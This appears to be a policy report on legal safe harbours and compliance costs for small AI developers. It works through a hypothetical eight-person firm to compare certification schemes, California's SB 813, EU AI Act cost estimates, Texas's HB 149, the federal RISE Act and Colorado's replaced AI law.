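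The certificate would not protect a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw it for non-compliance, and the government could withdraw the private body's licence. Ball also suggests weaker versions for legislators who find full protection too generous. They could limit the protection to incidents that cause less than a certain amount of damage, or replace it with a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care.

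Such a scheme would give a small team a clear answer, since the team either holds a certificate or does not. But the team could not estimate in advance the work needed to get one, because the law itself would contain almost no technical requirements. Ball left them out deliberately so that competing bodies could try different methods and update them quickly.

### How California's SB 813 lost its legal protection

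California's SB 813 began as an attempt to put a scheme of this kind into law. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, sponsored the bill. The drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how its legal protection shrank. (The original bill had nothing to do with AI. It concerned how long occupational therapists must keep client records.)

The first version of the AI bill made certification an affirmative defence to claims for injury or property damage. A developer would have had to prove only that its system was certified when the harm occurred. Legislators then replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care.

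By January 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption. It still provided for certification, but the trade association TechNet complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Consumer Attorneys of California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also opposed the bill at that stage. Removing the protection had therefore not won over all the critics, and it had taken away developers' main reason to volunteer for certification.

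A weaker provision about lawsuits appeared in the bill in July. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) attributes it and other changes to feedback from interested groups. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9 with the provision included. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined the system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

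This is not a safe harbour, because Fennick could show the court its audit but the judge or jury could give it as much or as little weight as they liked. A company accused of carelessness would normally try to introduce such evidence anyway. The provision also refers only to whether an audit took place, not whether the company passed, so a patient's lawyer might use an audit that found problems. The law does give developers one small protection, which is that failing to follow a standard under the Act does not by itself make a company liable.

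The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the state's Government Operations Agency has until the start of 2028 to set the criteria for IVOs. Using an IVO is voluntary. Where practicable, the agency must accept audits done for similar requirements, which could spare a small team some duplicate work. The law makes no other allowance for small developers.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the framework was a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. If she is right, SB 813 may eventually add to small developers' duties without having given them much protection.

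TechNet's letter to the Assembly committee mentioned two related schemes in other states, a pilot programme in Connecticut's SB 5 and Ohio's HB 628, which was still a proposal. The Ohio bill would give verified developers the strong presumption described earlier, so it is much closer to a real safe harbour than the law California enacted.

### How the standards compare

| Standard | Who writes it | Who checks | Lighter for small firms? | How sure can a team be that it has complied? |
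|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and profile | A US government agency | Nobody, unless a dispute arises | Each user chooses what is relevant | Not very, as there is no pass mark |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International committees of experts | A certification body | Shorter documents, same steps | Sure of the certificate, but not of what a court will make of it |
| EU harmonised standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Often the developer itself, then regulators | Yes, for documents and quality management | Fairly sure, for the requirements covered |
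| EU code of practice | Independent experts | The AI Office | To some extent | Moderately, as there is no presumption |
| Ball's proposal | Competing private bodies | The same bodies, every year | Only if a body offers it | Very, for suits over misuse |
| SB 813 | The state, drawing on existing standards | An IVO or other auditor | No | Not very, as the court decides |

The NIST framework is the easiest to adapt to an eight-person company, but its flexibility makes compliance hard to prove. The EU's approach is better for Fennick because it combines lighter paperwork with a presumption of compliance that regulators must respect. So far, though, that presumption covers Fennick's quality management system but not the accuracy of its tool.

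### Why vague standards lead to extra work

Uncertainty about a standard can cost a company more than meeting the standard would. Richard Craswell and John Calfee explained why in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). When a company cannot tell what a court will require, each additional precaution makes the court less likely to find that it fell short. The company may therefore take far more precautions than the law requires.

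Suppose Fennick expects a patient to sue for $100,000, and 100 hours of testing cost $10,000. Under a clear rule that 100 hours are enough, Fennick would spend $10,000 and win the case. Now suppose the law requires only "reasonable" testing, and Fennick's lawyer estimates the chances as follows.

| Hours of testing | Cost of testing | Chance that the court finds it enough | Expected damages | Total expected cost |
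|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 10% | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 100 | $10,000 | 50% | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| 200 | $20,000 | 80% | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 300 | $30,000 | 95% | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| 400 | $40,000 | 99% | $1,000 | $41,000 |

Fennick's best choice is 300 hours of testing, three times what the clear rule required. Its total expected cost rises from $10,000 to $35,000, partly because it still has a 5% chance of losing in court. Some of the additional testing may protect patients, but Fennick is choosing the amount to satisfy a court, and the last 100 hours may do little for anyone's safety.

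Craswell and Calfee also showed that uncertainty can lead companies to under-comply. If courts were so unpredictable that each 100 hours of testing improved Fennick's chances by only five percentage points, Fennick would be spending $10,000 to save $5,000, and would do better not to test at all. Vague wording leads to over-compliance when additional effort greatly improves a company's chances, and to under-compliance when it hardly improves them.

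A safe harbour can solve both problems if its qualifying standard is precise. If it requires only "substantial" compliance with the NIST framework, developers would be uncertain about the framework instead of the law, and Fennick's lawyer would have to draw up a similar table. But a precise rule, such as one of 100 hours, may be too strict for one tool and too lax for another. A legislature could reduce that risk by setting precise minimums for particular uses, such as sorting patients' messages, and updating them regularly.

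### Will certifiers compete to be lenient?

Certification gives small developers a clear answer about whether they meet the standards, but it is useful to the public only if certifiers are willing to fail their clients. A developer that chooses and pays its own certifier has a reason to look for an easy test at a low price, and a certifier that fails many applicants may lose business to more lenient ones.

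Ball replies that if a careless certifier's client causes a major harm, the government can revoke the certifier's licence, and all its other clients lose their protection too. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier known for leniency, even if its certificates are cheap.

The threat has some force. Suppose a certifier has 50 clients, and each independently has a 1% chance per year of causing a harm that would cost the certifier its licence. The chance that at least one of them does so is

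1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39.5%.

Few developers would want a certificate with those odds. But the threat gives each client little reason to reduce its own risk. If one of the 50 eliminated its risk completely, the figure would fall only to 38.9%. A small team also has no good way to find out how strictly the certifier treats the other 49.

The government may also hesitate to revoke a certifier's licence, because doing so would remove protection from 49 developers that had caused no harm, and the small ones might struggle to pay for a new audit. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the government to reserve it for serious misconduct. A certifier could therefore be somewhat lenient without losing its licence.

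SB 813 deals with the problem more directly. An IVO may charge market rates, but its fee cannot depend on the result of the assessment. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending or terminating IVOs that have conflicts of interest or ignore appropriate standards. These rules prevent a developer from paying extra for a pass, but it can still choose a different IVO next year. Because an audit gives developers so little legal protection, they would lose little if their IVO were terminated.

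Evidence from another industry suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid greatly affects how honestly they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Measuring pollution is simpler than judging an AI system, so lenient AI auditors might be harder to catch.

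A legislature could adopt the same arrangement for AI. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic has proposed something similar for frontier developers, with government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent. A pool could also help small teams if developers paid into it according to their revenue. But random assignment would end the competition for clients that Ball relies on to keep audits cheap and encourage new methods. As a compromise, developers could choose their certifier while the state pays for random rechecks.

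## What it costs a small team to qualify

An auditor's fee is only part of what a developer spends to enter a safe harbour. The developer also has to find out which rules apply, write the policies and test the product, then keep all of it up to date. Some of this work happens only once, some recurs for each product, and some grows with the number of customers.

| Part of the cost | Fixed for the firm | Repeats for each product | Grows with use |
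|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out which rules apply | Reading the law, paying a lawyer | Checking each new use and place of sale | Very little |
| Policies and records | Safety policy, staff training | Technical file, notes on training data | Storing logs |
| Testing | Test tools and methods | Tests of each product and major update | Looking into faults that customers report |
| Outside assessment | Audit of the management system | Review of the product's file | Very little |
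| Yearly upkeep | Repeat audits, following changes in the law | Updating the file | Monitoring, incident reports |

If Fennick launched a second tool, it could reuse its safety policy but would have to test the new tool from the beginning.

### Cost as a share of revenue

The burden on a company depends on how these costs compare with its income:

cost share = (F + v × n) / R

F is the firm's fixed cost, v is the cost per product, n is the number of products and R is annual revenue. The formula leaves out costs that grow with use, since more use usually brings in more revenue to pay for them.

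A team of eight, like Fennick, but with $1.5 million in revenue and one product, would pay $60,000 if F is $45,000 and v is $15,000. That is 4% of its revenue. The same bill would be 0.012% of revenue for a firm with $500 million in revenue.

A firm that large would probably sell more than one product, but even with 40 products at the same prices, it would pay $645,000, or 0.13% of its revenue. A second product would raise the small team's cost to 5% of its revenue until the product began to sell.

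Many start-ups have hardly any revenue, so for them it makes more sense to measure the cost in time. A team that spends $100,000 a month could have kept going for another 18 days on $60,000.

The $60,000 is only an illustration. Published estimates range from a few thousand dollars to several hundred thousand, mostly because they count different things.

### The EU's 2021 estimates

The most detailed estimates for AI date from before the AI Act became law. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, worked out for the European Commission what its planned rules would cost. They assumed an average AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks each requirement would involve and estimated the time with standard tables from Germany's statistical office. The total came to 343 hours a year,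 which they priced at €32 an hour. They added €18,300 for extra staff, security testing and data.

| Requirement | Yearly cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost. Companies would do some of this work even without a law, and the researchers expected this to reduce the extra cost to €18,629, or 11%, by 2025.

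These figures are probably too low for a small team. At a workshop on the study, most of the experts thought €32 an hour was less than AI specialists earn. Doubling the rate would raise the total to about €40,250. The figures also exclude fees for outside lawyers and consultants, whom small firms are more likely to need because they have no legal staff.

A quality management system costs much more. Renda and colleagues estimate that a company starting from nothing would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and get one product through an outside assessment, plus €71,400 a year. Their main source was Koen Cobbaert, a health-software expert at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching a single medical device. Six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey considered his figures the most realistic.

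To adapt the figures to smaller companies, the researchers treated roughly half of most costs as fixed and let the rest vary with the number of staff. They treated yearly upkeep as entirely fixed. For a company of eight with no system in place, their method gives a first-year cost of

€167,100 + (€97,300 × 8/100) ≈ €175,000

at the low end, and

€235,625 + (€165,825 × 8/100) ≈ €249,000

at the high end. That is nearly two-thirds of what a company of 100 would pay. It comes to at least €21,900 per employee, compared with €2,600 to €4,000 at the larger company. Fennick would be spending between 17% and 25% of its revenue, on top of the yearly cost of meeting the requirements themselves.

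Fennick could probably spend less. The estimate includes €62,400 for a full-time employee to look after the system, and a company of eight is unlikely to hire one. If somebody did the job one day a week, Fennick would save about €50,000. The estimate also includes outside audits, which most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems do not need. Without these, the first-year cost falls to between €79,000 and €133,000. The simplified quality management system that the AI Act now allows should reduce it further.

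### How the EU figures became a dispute

The Center for Data Innovation (2021), a think tank that opposed much of the draft Act, used the study to argue that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. It also estimated that the Act would cost a small business up to €400,000 for one high-risk product.

CEPS, the research institute that led the EU study, objected to both numbers. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which CEPS had assumed to be a tenth of the total, and applied in full only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. The think tank had apparently applied it to all spending on AI.

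CEPS suspected that the think tank had reached €400,000 by adding the top set-up cost of €330,000 to the yearly €71,400. Both numbers are for Cobbaert's company of 100, but according to Tech Monitor, the think tank was writing about businesses with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. For a company of 50, Renda and colleagues had estimated €216,000 to €319,000. The €400,000 was therefore too high, but the correct figure would still worry most small companies.

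Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, published a paper arguing that the cost of a quality management system would cut an average small firm's profits by 40%. The calculation assumes a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, so the system would take €400,000 out of a €1 million profit. Most of that is a one-off expense. In later years, the firm would pay €71,400 a year, or about 7% of its profit. For a firm with Fennick's revenue, both percentages would be far higher.

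The European Commission's estimates were much lower. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) puts compliance at up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, and checking compliance at another 2–5%. A more detailed Commission table gives €6,000 to €7,000 per application at the start, €5,000 to €8,000 in recurring costs and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. On those figures, Fennick would pay at most €22,500 in its first year, or just over 2% of its revenue.

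The gap comes largely from the quality management system. The table has daily and hourly rates for auditing one, but no cost for setting one up. Commission staff argued in a magazine article, which ITIF (2021), the think tank's parent organisation, reposted, that including this cost would be misleading because most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system. That may be true of medical device manufacturers, but Renda and colleagues thought small firms were less likely to have one. The higher estimates are the better guide for a start-up selling its first product.

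Neither side disputed that small firms would pay about as much as large ones for a high-risk system. The Commission said so in its summary, but refused to exempt small firms because a small software company can affect millions of people. Its answer to the problem was that most small firms would not be affected, since the obligations concerned only high-risk uses. Ireland's Department of Enterprise cites this finding in *AI Act*. It is reassuring for the average small firm, but not for a company like Fennick if its only product is high-risk.

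### What the 2026 amendments may save

When the Commission proposed the amendments that the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2026, it estimated total savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million. It expected small firms and small mid-caps to benefit particularly, but did not break down the total by company size in its explanation of the proposal, so the estimate does not show how much Fennick would save.

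*The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (Jacques Delors Centre, 2026) criticises the savings estimates for the wider package as too simple and one-sided, and warns that other effects could outweigh the savings. One such effect might be the cost to a small developer of preparing for a deadline that later moved. A company that had already paid for a full quality management system by early 2026 would save little from the simplified version.

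### Certification prices

Certification bodies rarely publish their prices for ISO/IEC 42001, and quotes vary with the company and the scope of its system. They generally charge by the auditor's day, so the cost can be roughly estimated from the length of the audits. For ISO/IEC 27001, a related standard on information security, the usual starting point for a company with up to ten staff is five days of auditing, followed by a shorter audit in each of the next two years that takes about a third as long. If the ISO/IEC 42001 audits took the same time and cost €1,550 a day, the rate in the EU study, Fennick would pay about €13,000 over three years.

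Preparing for the audit could easily cost as much again. Spending 300 hours of staff time on it would add €9,600 even at the EU study's low hourly rate. That excludes what Fennick would pay an outsider for the internal audit and what it would spend on testing its product.

The Pentagon has published unusually detailed cost estimates for a comparable scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires defence contractors to show that they protect sensitive government information. At Level 1, contractors check themselves against 15 basic requirements every year. Level 2 has 110 requirements, and many contractors need an outside assessment every three years. The estimates below are from the final rule of October 2024.

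| Type of assessment | Small contractor | Larger contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment, each year | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| Level 2, outside assessment, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |

A small contractor would pay 89% as much as a larger one for the outside assessment, but more than the larger one for the self-assessment. The Pentagon assumed that small contractors had simpler computer systems but relied more on outside IT companies. Level 2 would cost the eight-person team with $1.5 million in revenue about $35,000 a year, or 2.3% of its revenue.

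Those figures leave out the cost of most of the security measures, because earlier contract rules already required them. A company new to defence work would have to pay for the measures as well as the assessment. An official estimate for an AI safe harbour could similarly understate the cost if it counted only the audit and assumed that developers already followed the qualifying standard.

### California's estimates for automated decisions

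California's privacy regulator has estimated the cost of rules that cover some uses of AI. The rules concern automated decisions about people, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. In 2024 it estimated that a draft would cost about 52,000 businesses roughly $3.5 billion in the first year, an average of $67,000 each. That average includes very large companies as well as small ones, and much of the money would go on cybersecurity.

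The agency narrowed the rules before adopting them in 2025. Its staff estimated that the changes cut the first-year cost of the section on automated decisions from $834 million to $143 million, mainly because far fewer businesses would have to comply. Narrowing the rules therefore saved businesses much more than a safe harbour could have, because most of them no longer had to prove compliance.

The eight-person team might not have to comply with California's privacy law. The law generally covers a business only if its revenue exceeds about $26.6 million, it buys, sells or shares the personal data of at least 100,000 people or households, or it makes at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such data. A small team that supplies a covered business may still have to answer that customer's questions about its product.

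### Three figures from the American debate

Opponents of state AI laws often cite three other figures, all of which appear in an opinion article in Fortune: compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems, small businesses in California pay nearly $16,000 a year, and higher compliance costs can turn a 13% profit margin into a 7% loss.

The article attributes the figure of about 17% to industry estimates, but it matches the figure in the 2021 EU study. Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of complying with a draft European law for a high-risk system at a company that did none of the required work already. They did not study any American state law. They also could not measure what companies had actually spent, since the European law did not yet exist.

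The article gives no source or method for its figure of nearly $16,000. The figure is the cost of California's privacy and cybersecurity requirements, so a new safe harbour for AI would not necessarily reduce it. If those requirements applied to the eight-person team, the cost would be about 1% of its revenue.

*Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023) simulates a start-up with $2 million in revenue whose fixed compliance costs triple from $200,000 to $600,000. The extra $400,000 is 20% of revenue, so the start-up's margin falls from 13% to minus 7%. The same increase lowers the margin of a simulated "tech giant" with $20 million in revenue from 22% to 20%.

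The arithmetic is correct, but Wu and Liu did not derive the tripling from any particular law. If the fixed costs had risen by half instead, the start-up's margin would have been 8%. Those costs would have to rise by 130% to eliminate its profit.

Wu and Liu were the chief operating officer and chief executive of PerceptIn, a self-driving vehicle start-up, although the *Fortune* article credits their simulation to Harvard Kennedy School researchers. A version of their paper, *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, appeared in the *Kennedy School Review*, a student publication at the school. Their jobs gave them direct knowledge of the company's spending, but also an interest in the argument.

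The article also attributes PerceptIn's experience to American rules. It reports that the company budgeted $10,000 and paid more than $344,000 per project. But in Wu and Liu's account, the $10,000 budget was for a pilot in a European city, where officials asked for plans covering 40 risk scenarios and the work cost $200,000. Their other examples are $300,000 a year for a test site in China and $500,000 for a publicity campaign to win over officials in Japan. The $344,000 was the average across deployments, compared with about $150,000 for research and development.

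These are large sums for a start-up, and they show that compliance can cost far more than a company expects. In the European case, each answer from PerceptIn's engineers led to more questions from the regulator. A clear qualifying standard might have prevented this. But a company that puts driverless vehicles on public roads needs much more official approval than one that sells office software, so PerceptIn's costs are a poor guide to what most small AI teams would pay.

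### Why mid-sized firms may pay the most

The estimates so far cover particular rules. Trebbi and Zhang, working with Michael Simkovic, looked at regulation as a whole and found that mid-sized firms spend the largest share of their wage bill on compliance. They estimated that share using American data from 2002 to 2014, combining information on the jobs people did at each workplace with descriptions of the tasks in each job.

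On average, firms spent 1.34% of their payroll on regulatory work by their own staff, covering every kind of regulation from tax to workplace safety. If the eight-person team spent $1 million a year on wages, that share would be $13,400 a year. A $60,000 AI safe harbour would cost the team more than four times that amount.

Lighter rules for small firms could produce the peak at around 500 employees. Suppose a firm with 40 staff is exempt from a rule, a firm with 500 pays $1 million to comply, and a firm with 10,000 pays $5 million. The cost per employee is then zero, $2,000 and $500. The mid-sized firm is too large for the exemption but has far fewer employees than the largest firm to spread the cost across.

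If AI laws follow the same pattern, a company of 300 may need help more than Fennick does. The EU's decision to extend some concessions to small mid-caps makes sense for that reason. If a safe harbour ended abruptly at 50 employees, a company would lose its protection just as its other duties increased.

The study may understate the burden on the smallest firms. It measures the work of a company's own employees, but a team of eight is more likely to pay an outside lawyer or accountant. The data may also not count a founder's weekend of filling in forms as regulatory work. Firms that never entered a market because of the cost have no wage bill to measure.

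### Could AI do the compliance work?

Some of these costs may fall as AI improves. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026), O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI systems will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply. They disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both think automation could ease the trade-off between safety and innovation.

They expect AI to track changes in the law, turn legal requirements into company procedures, draft reports, train staff and answer regulators' questions. It could also run safety tests, search for weaknesses in other AI systems and watch for incidents. Fennick, for example, could use a program that reads a new rule, compares it with the company's test records and drafts the missing documents.

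Other costs would remain even with automation. Data centres still need guards, and some safety tests need people to try to break the system. If a law made developers wait six months before releasing a model, software could not shorten the wait. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore expect automation to reduce costs less than does the law professor Paul Ohm, who has argued that it will push them close to zero.

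The EU study gives a rough idea of how much Fennick might save. If AI did 80% of the 343 hours of in-house work, the yearly cost of one system would fall from €29,277 to about €20,500. The original figure also includes €12,800 for additional staff. If AI replaced 80% of that too, about €10,250 would remain, more than half of it for outside security testing and data. But much of the staff time is for human oversight, which the law requires so that a person can step in when the AI is wrong.

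The cost of outside assessment may be harder to reduce. An auditor could use AI to read Fennick's documents faster, but would lower the fee only if other auditors were competing for the work. The auditor would also need to check that the documents were true, since AI makes it easy to write a convincing account of tests that nobody ran.

There is little measured evidence so far on how much AI tools reduce the cost of compliance. O'Keefe and Frazier cite compliance professionals who report benefits from the tools and companies that sell them, but warn readers to be sceptical of the sellers' claims. They do not measure how much money a firm has saved. A useful test would compare similar small teams with and without the tools, counting the time spent correcting mistakes as well as the time saved.

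Because the savings are uncertain, O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that some laws should take effect only once automation has made compliance cheap. They call this an automatability trigger. In their example, a rule about exporting dangerous models would start only after the US commerce secretary found a tool that could identify those models for no more than $10,000 per evaluation. The tool would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of safe models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones.

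For the eight-person team, one such evaluation would cost at most 0.67% of revenue. The trigger would limit the price directly, whereas a size exemption only decides who has to pay it. But a dangerous capability might arrive before a cheap tool to test for it, and the rule would then start too late. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this risk, and that regulators would struggle to predict how much a tool would save each firm.

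They also propose a safe harbour for companies that properly use an approved tool. Such a company could receive a rebuttable presumption that it had complied, or even conclusive protection from negligence suits, but would lose the protection if it gave the tool false or incomplete information. They suggest that regulators might wait until several suppliers offer suitable tools, because a single supplier could charge so much that only large firms would benefit.

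## What the legal protection is worth

When an AI product hurts somebody, the state may seek a penalty under its AI law, and the injured person may sue for damages. A legal protection that shields the developer from the penalty may not shield it from the lawsuit.

Suppose Fennick sells its message-sorting tool to a clinic in Texas. A patient writes to the clinic in Spanish about chest pain, the tool ranks the message as routine, and the patient has a heart attack before a nurse reads it. The patient suspects the tool puts Spanish messages last, so he complains to the state and hires a lawyer.

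### The state's case in Texas

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149, 2025) has been in force since January 2026 and has no size limit. It leaves enforcement almost entirely to the state's attorney general, who had until September 2026 to set up an online complaint form.

Fennick would first receive a civil investigative demand, an official request for information. The attorney general may ask what the tool is for, what data Fennick used, how it measures the tool's performance, what the known limitations are and how it monitors the tool after release. No defence applies at this stage, so Fennick would have to answer, and would be wise to pay a lawyer to check the answers. It could reply much faster if it already kept a file under the NIST framework.

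The attorney general then decides whether Fennick broke a rule. HB 149 has few rules for private developers, and most concern the developer's intent. For example, it bans developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a difference in results between groups does not by itself prove that intent. If Fennick only tested too few Spanish messages, it did not break this rule and the state's case should end here. The ban's narrow wording protects a team that made an honest mistake better than any later defence does.

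If the attorney general still believes that Fennick broke the law, the office must send Fennick a written notice naming the provisions involved. Fennick then has 60 days to cure the violation by fixing the tool, changing its internal policies to prevent a repeat, and sending a written statement with supporting documents. If it does all this in time, the attorney general cannot sue.

If it does not, the state can ask a court for an injunction, its legal costs and a penalty.

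| Type of violation | Civil penalty |
|---|---|
| Curable, or a breach of the statement about a cure | $10,000 to $12,000 per violation |
| Uncurable | $80,000 to $200,000 per violation |
| Continuing | $2,000 to $40,000 per day |

The act does not specify how to count violations. If a court treated each of 50 wrongly ranked messages as a separate curable violation, Fennick would owe between $500,000 and $600,000.

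In court, Fennick would start with a rebuttable presumption that it used reasonable care. This adds little protection, because the state has to prove intent anyway.

The self-discovery defence is stronger. A court cannot hold Fennick liable if the company discovered the violation through feedback from somebody who believed there was one, through testing, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review. An internal review counts only if Fennick substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

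Following the NIST profile is therefore not a defence by itself, and a company that followed it closely but missed the violation might have no defence. A company that found the violation in a test would have one even if it had ignored the profile. Fennick could argue that the attorney general's own letter was "feedback", but a judge might well reject that reading because it would give every defendant a defence. The act also does not specify whether a company must find the violation before the state does, or fix it afterwards. Still, the defence is cheap to prepare for, since Fennick needs dated test records but no certificate.

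Fennick has a separate defence if somebody else used the tool in a way the act prohibits. If the clinic had deliberately set the tool to put Spanish messages last, the clinic would be responsible rather than Fennick.

### The patient's case and the RISE Act

The patient's lawyer would sue Fennick for negligence, and nothing in HB 149 would stop that suit.

The RISE Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025), deals with this kind of claim. Unlike Ball's certificate, it would make a developer immune from civil liability for its product's own errors while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client.

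To qualify, Fennick would have to publish a model card and a model specification before releasing the tool, and keep both up to date. The model card describes the training data, test results, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The model specification is roughly the set of instructions that shape how the product behaves. Fennick could leave out trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. It would also have to give the clinic clear documentation of the tool's known limitations and the ways it fails.

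The bill has no size limit and requires no audit, so a small team could qualify mainly by writing good documents. Two conditions could still cause trouble for Fennick. It would need its model's supplier to describe the training data. Its model card must also be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", and its eight people might struggle to meet that standard if a court compared Fennick with a large company.

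The immunity also depends on when the injury happens. Suppose Fennick discovers on March 1 that the tool often misreads Spanish messages about chest pain. It then has 30 days to update its documents. If the patient's heart attack happens on March 20, Fennick keeps its immunity unless it behaved recklessly. Fennick loses its immunity for that injury if the heart attack happens on April 15, it still has not updated the documents, and a warning would have led the nurse to check the message. The same 30-day limit applies to each new version, so a team that releases one every week would be revising its documents constantly.

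A patient's lawyer would look for a way around the immunity. The bill does not protect developers from claims based on recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation, so the lawyer might allege that Fennick knew about the problem with Spanish messages and sold the tool anyway. A court would need evidence of what Fennick knew to decide that, and the company would be paying its own lawyer in the meantime. The patient's lawyer could also argue that no professional had used the tool, if the clinic's software filed the message away before a doctor or nurse was involved.

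### How Colorado repealed its defence

Colorado's legislature wrote a defence into its AI law and then removed it, along with the related duties. In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, SB 24-205. The law required developers of "high-risk" AI, and the companies that use it ("deployers"), to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by it. High-risk AI meant tools that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) lists documentation, disclosures, risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reports among the law's requirements.

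The law also had a rebuttable presumption, affirmative defences and an exemption for small deployers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a data protection think tank. A company that met the law's specific requirements would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. The affirmative defence was for companies that found and fixed a violation while following a recognised framework, such as NIST's or ISO/IEC 42001. A small team would therefore have had to pay for a risk-management programme before it could use the defence.

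None of this took effect. Governor Jared Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), and businesses pressed for changes. One bill would have exempted companies with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in annual revenue, but the Colorado General Assembly did not enact it in that form. In August 2025, legislators postponed the law's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. A working group set up by the governor published a proposal in March 2026, though its members thought the proposal needed more work, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

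On April 9, 2026, xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued to block the law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026). It argued mainly that the law violated its freedom of speech. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that two weeks later the US Justice Department asked to join the case, arguing that the law also violated the constitutional right to equal protection. Colorado's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement. A magistrate judge then barred enforcement until the court ruled on a motion that xAI planned to file, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

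Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. It passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Polis signed it on May 14, less than seven weeks before the old law was due to start. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the judge's order also covers any replacement passed in that session, so the lawsuit could delay enforcement.

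The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the general duty of care and the requirements for impact assessments and a risk-management programme. It also drops the presumption, the affirmative defences and the small-deployer exemption. A developer must now tell its customers the tool's purpose, the kinds of data it was trained on, its known limitations and how a person should review its output. It must also tell them about important updates and keep records for three years. A deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool, explain unfavourable decisions within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review.

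Most of this would not apply to Fennick's message-sorting tool, because the law largely exempts health-care providers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and companies that work for them. The exemption does not extend to employment decisions, so if Fennick adapted its software to rank applicants for nursing jobs, it would have to supply the documents.

According to the law firm blog Byte Back (2026), a cure period replaces the affirmative defence. If the attorney general thinks a cure is possible, a company gets 60 days' notice before any enforcement action. Companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly may not get the notice, and the cure period provision expires on January 1, 2030. After that, a first mistake could lead directly to a penalty of up to $20,000 per violation, the maximum given in ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*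 (2026).

For a small team, the cure period is easier to use than the old defence because it requires no framework, certificate or advance preparation. Legislators do not seem to expect much enforcement. They gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would create work for 0.4 of an employee.

### Whether Colorado still exempts small companies

Published advice conflicts on whether Colorado's AI law still exempts small companies. The IT services company CMIT Solutions advises in its *Colorado AI Law Update* (2026) that the law generally does not treat businesses with 40 or fewer employees as deployers. Alston & Bird and the National Law Review report that the small-business exemption is gone.

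The enrolled text, the final version that both chambers passed, supports the lawyers. It defines a deployer as a person doing business in Colorado that deploys a covered system, with no minimum number of employees. The definition of a developer has no size limit either. The exemptions at the end of the law cover insurers, health-care organisations and medical devices, among others, but none depends on a company's size.

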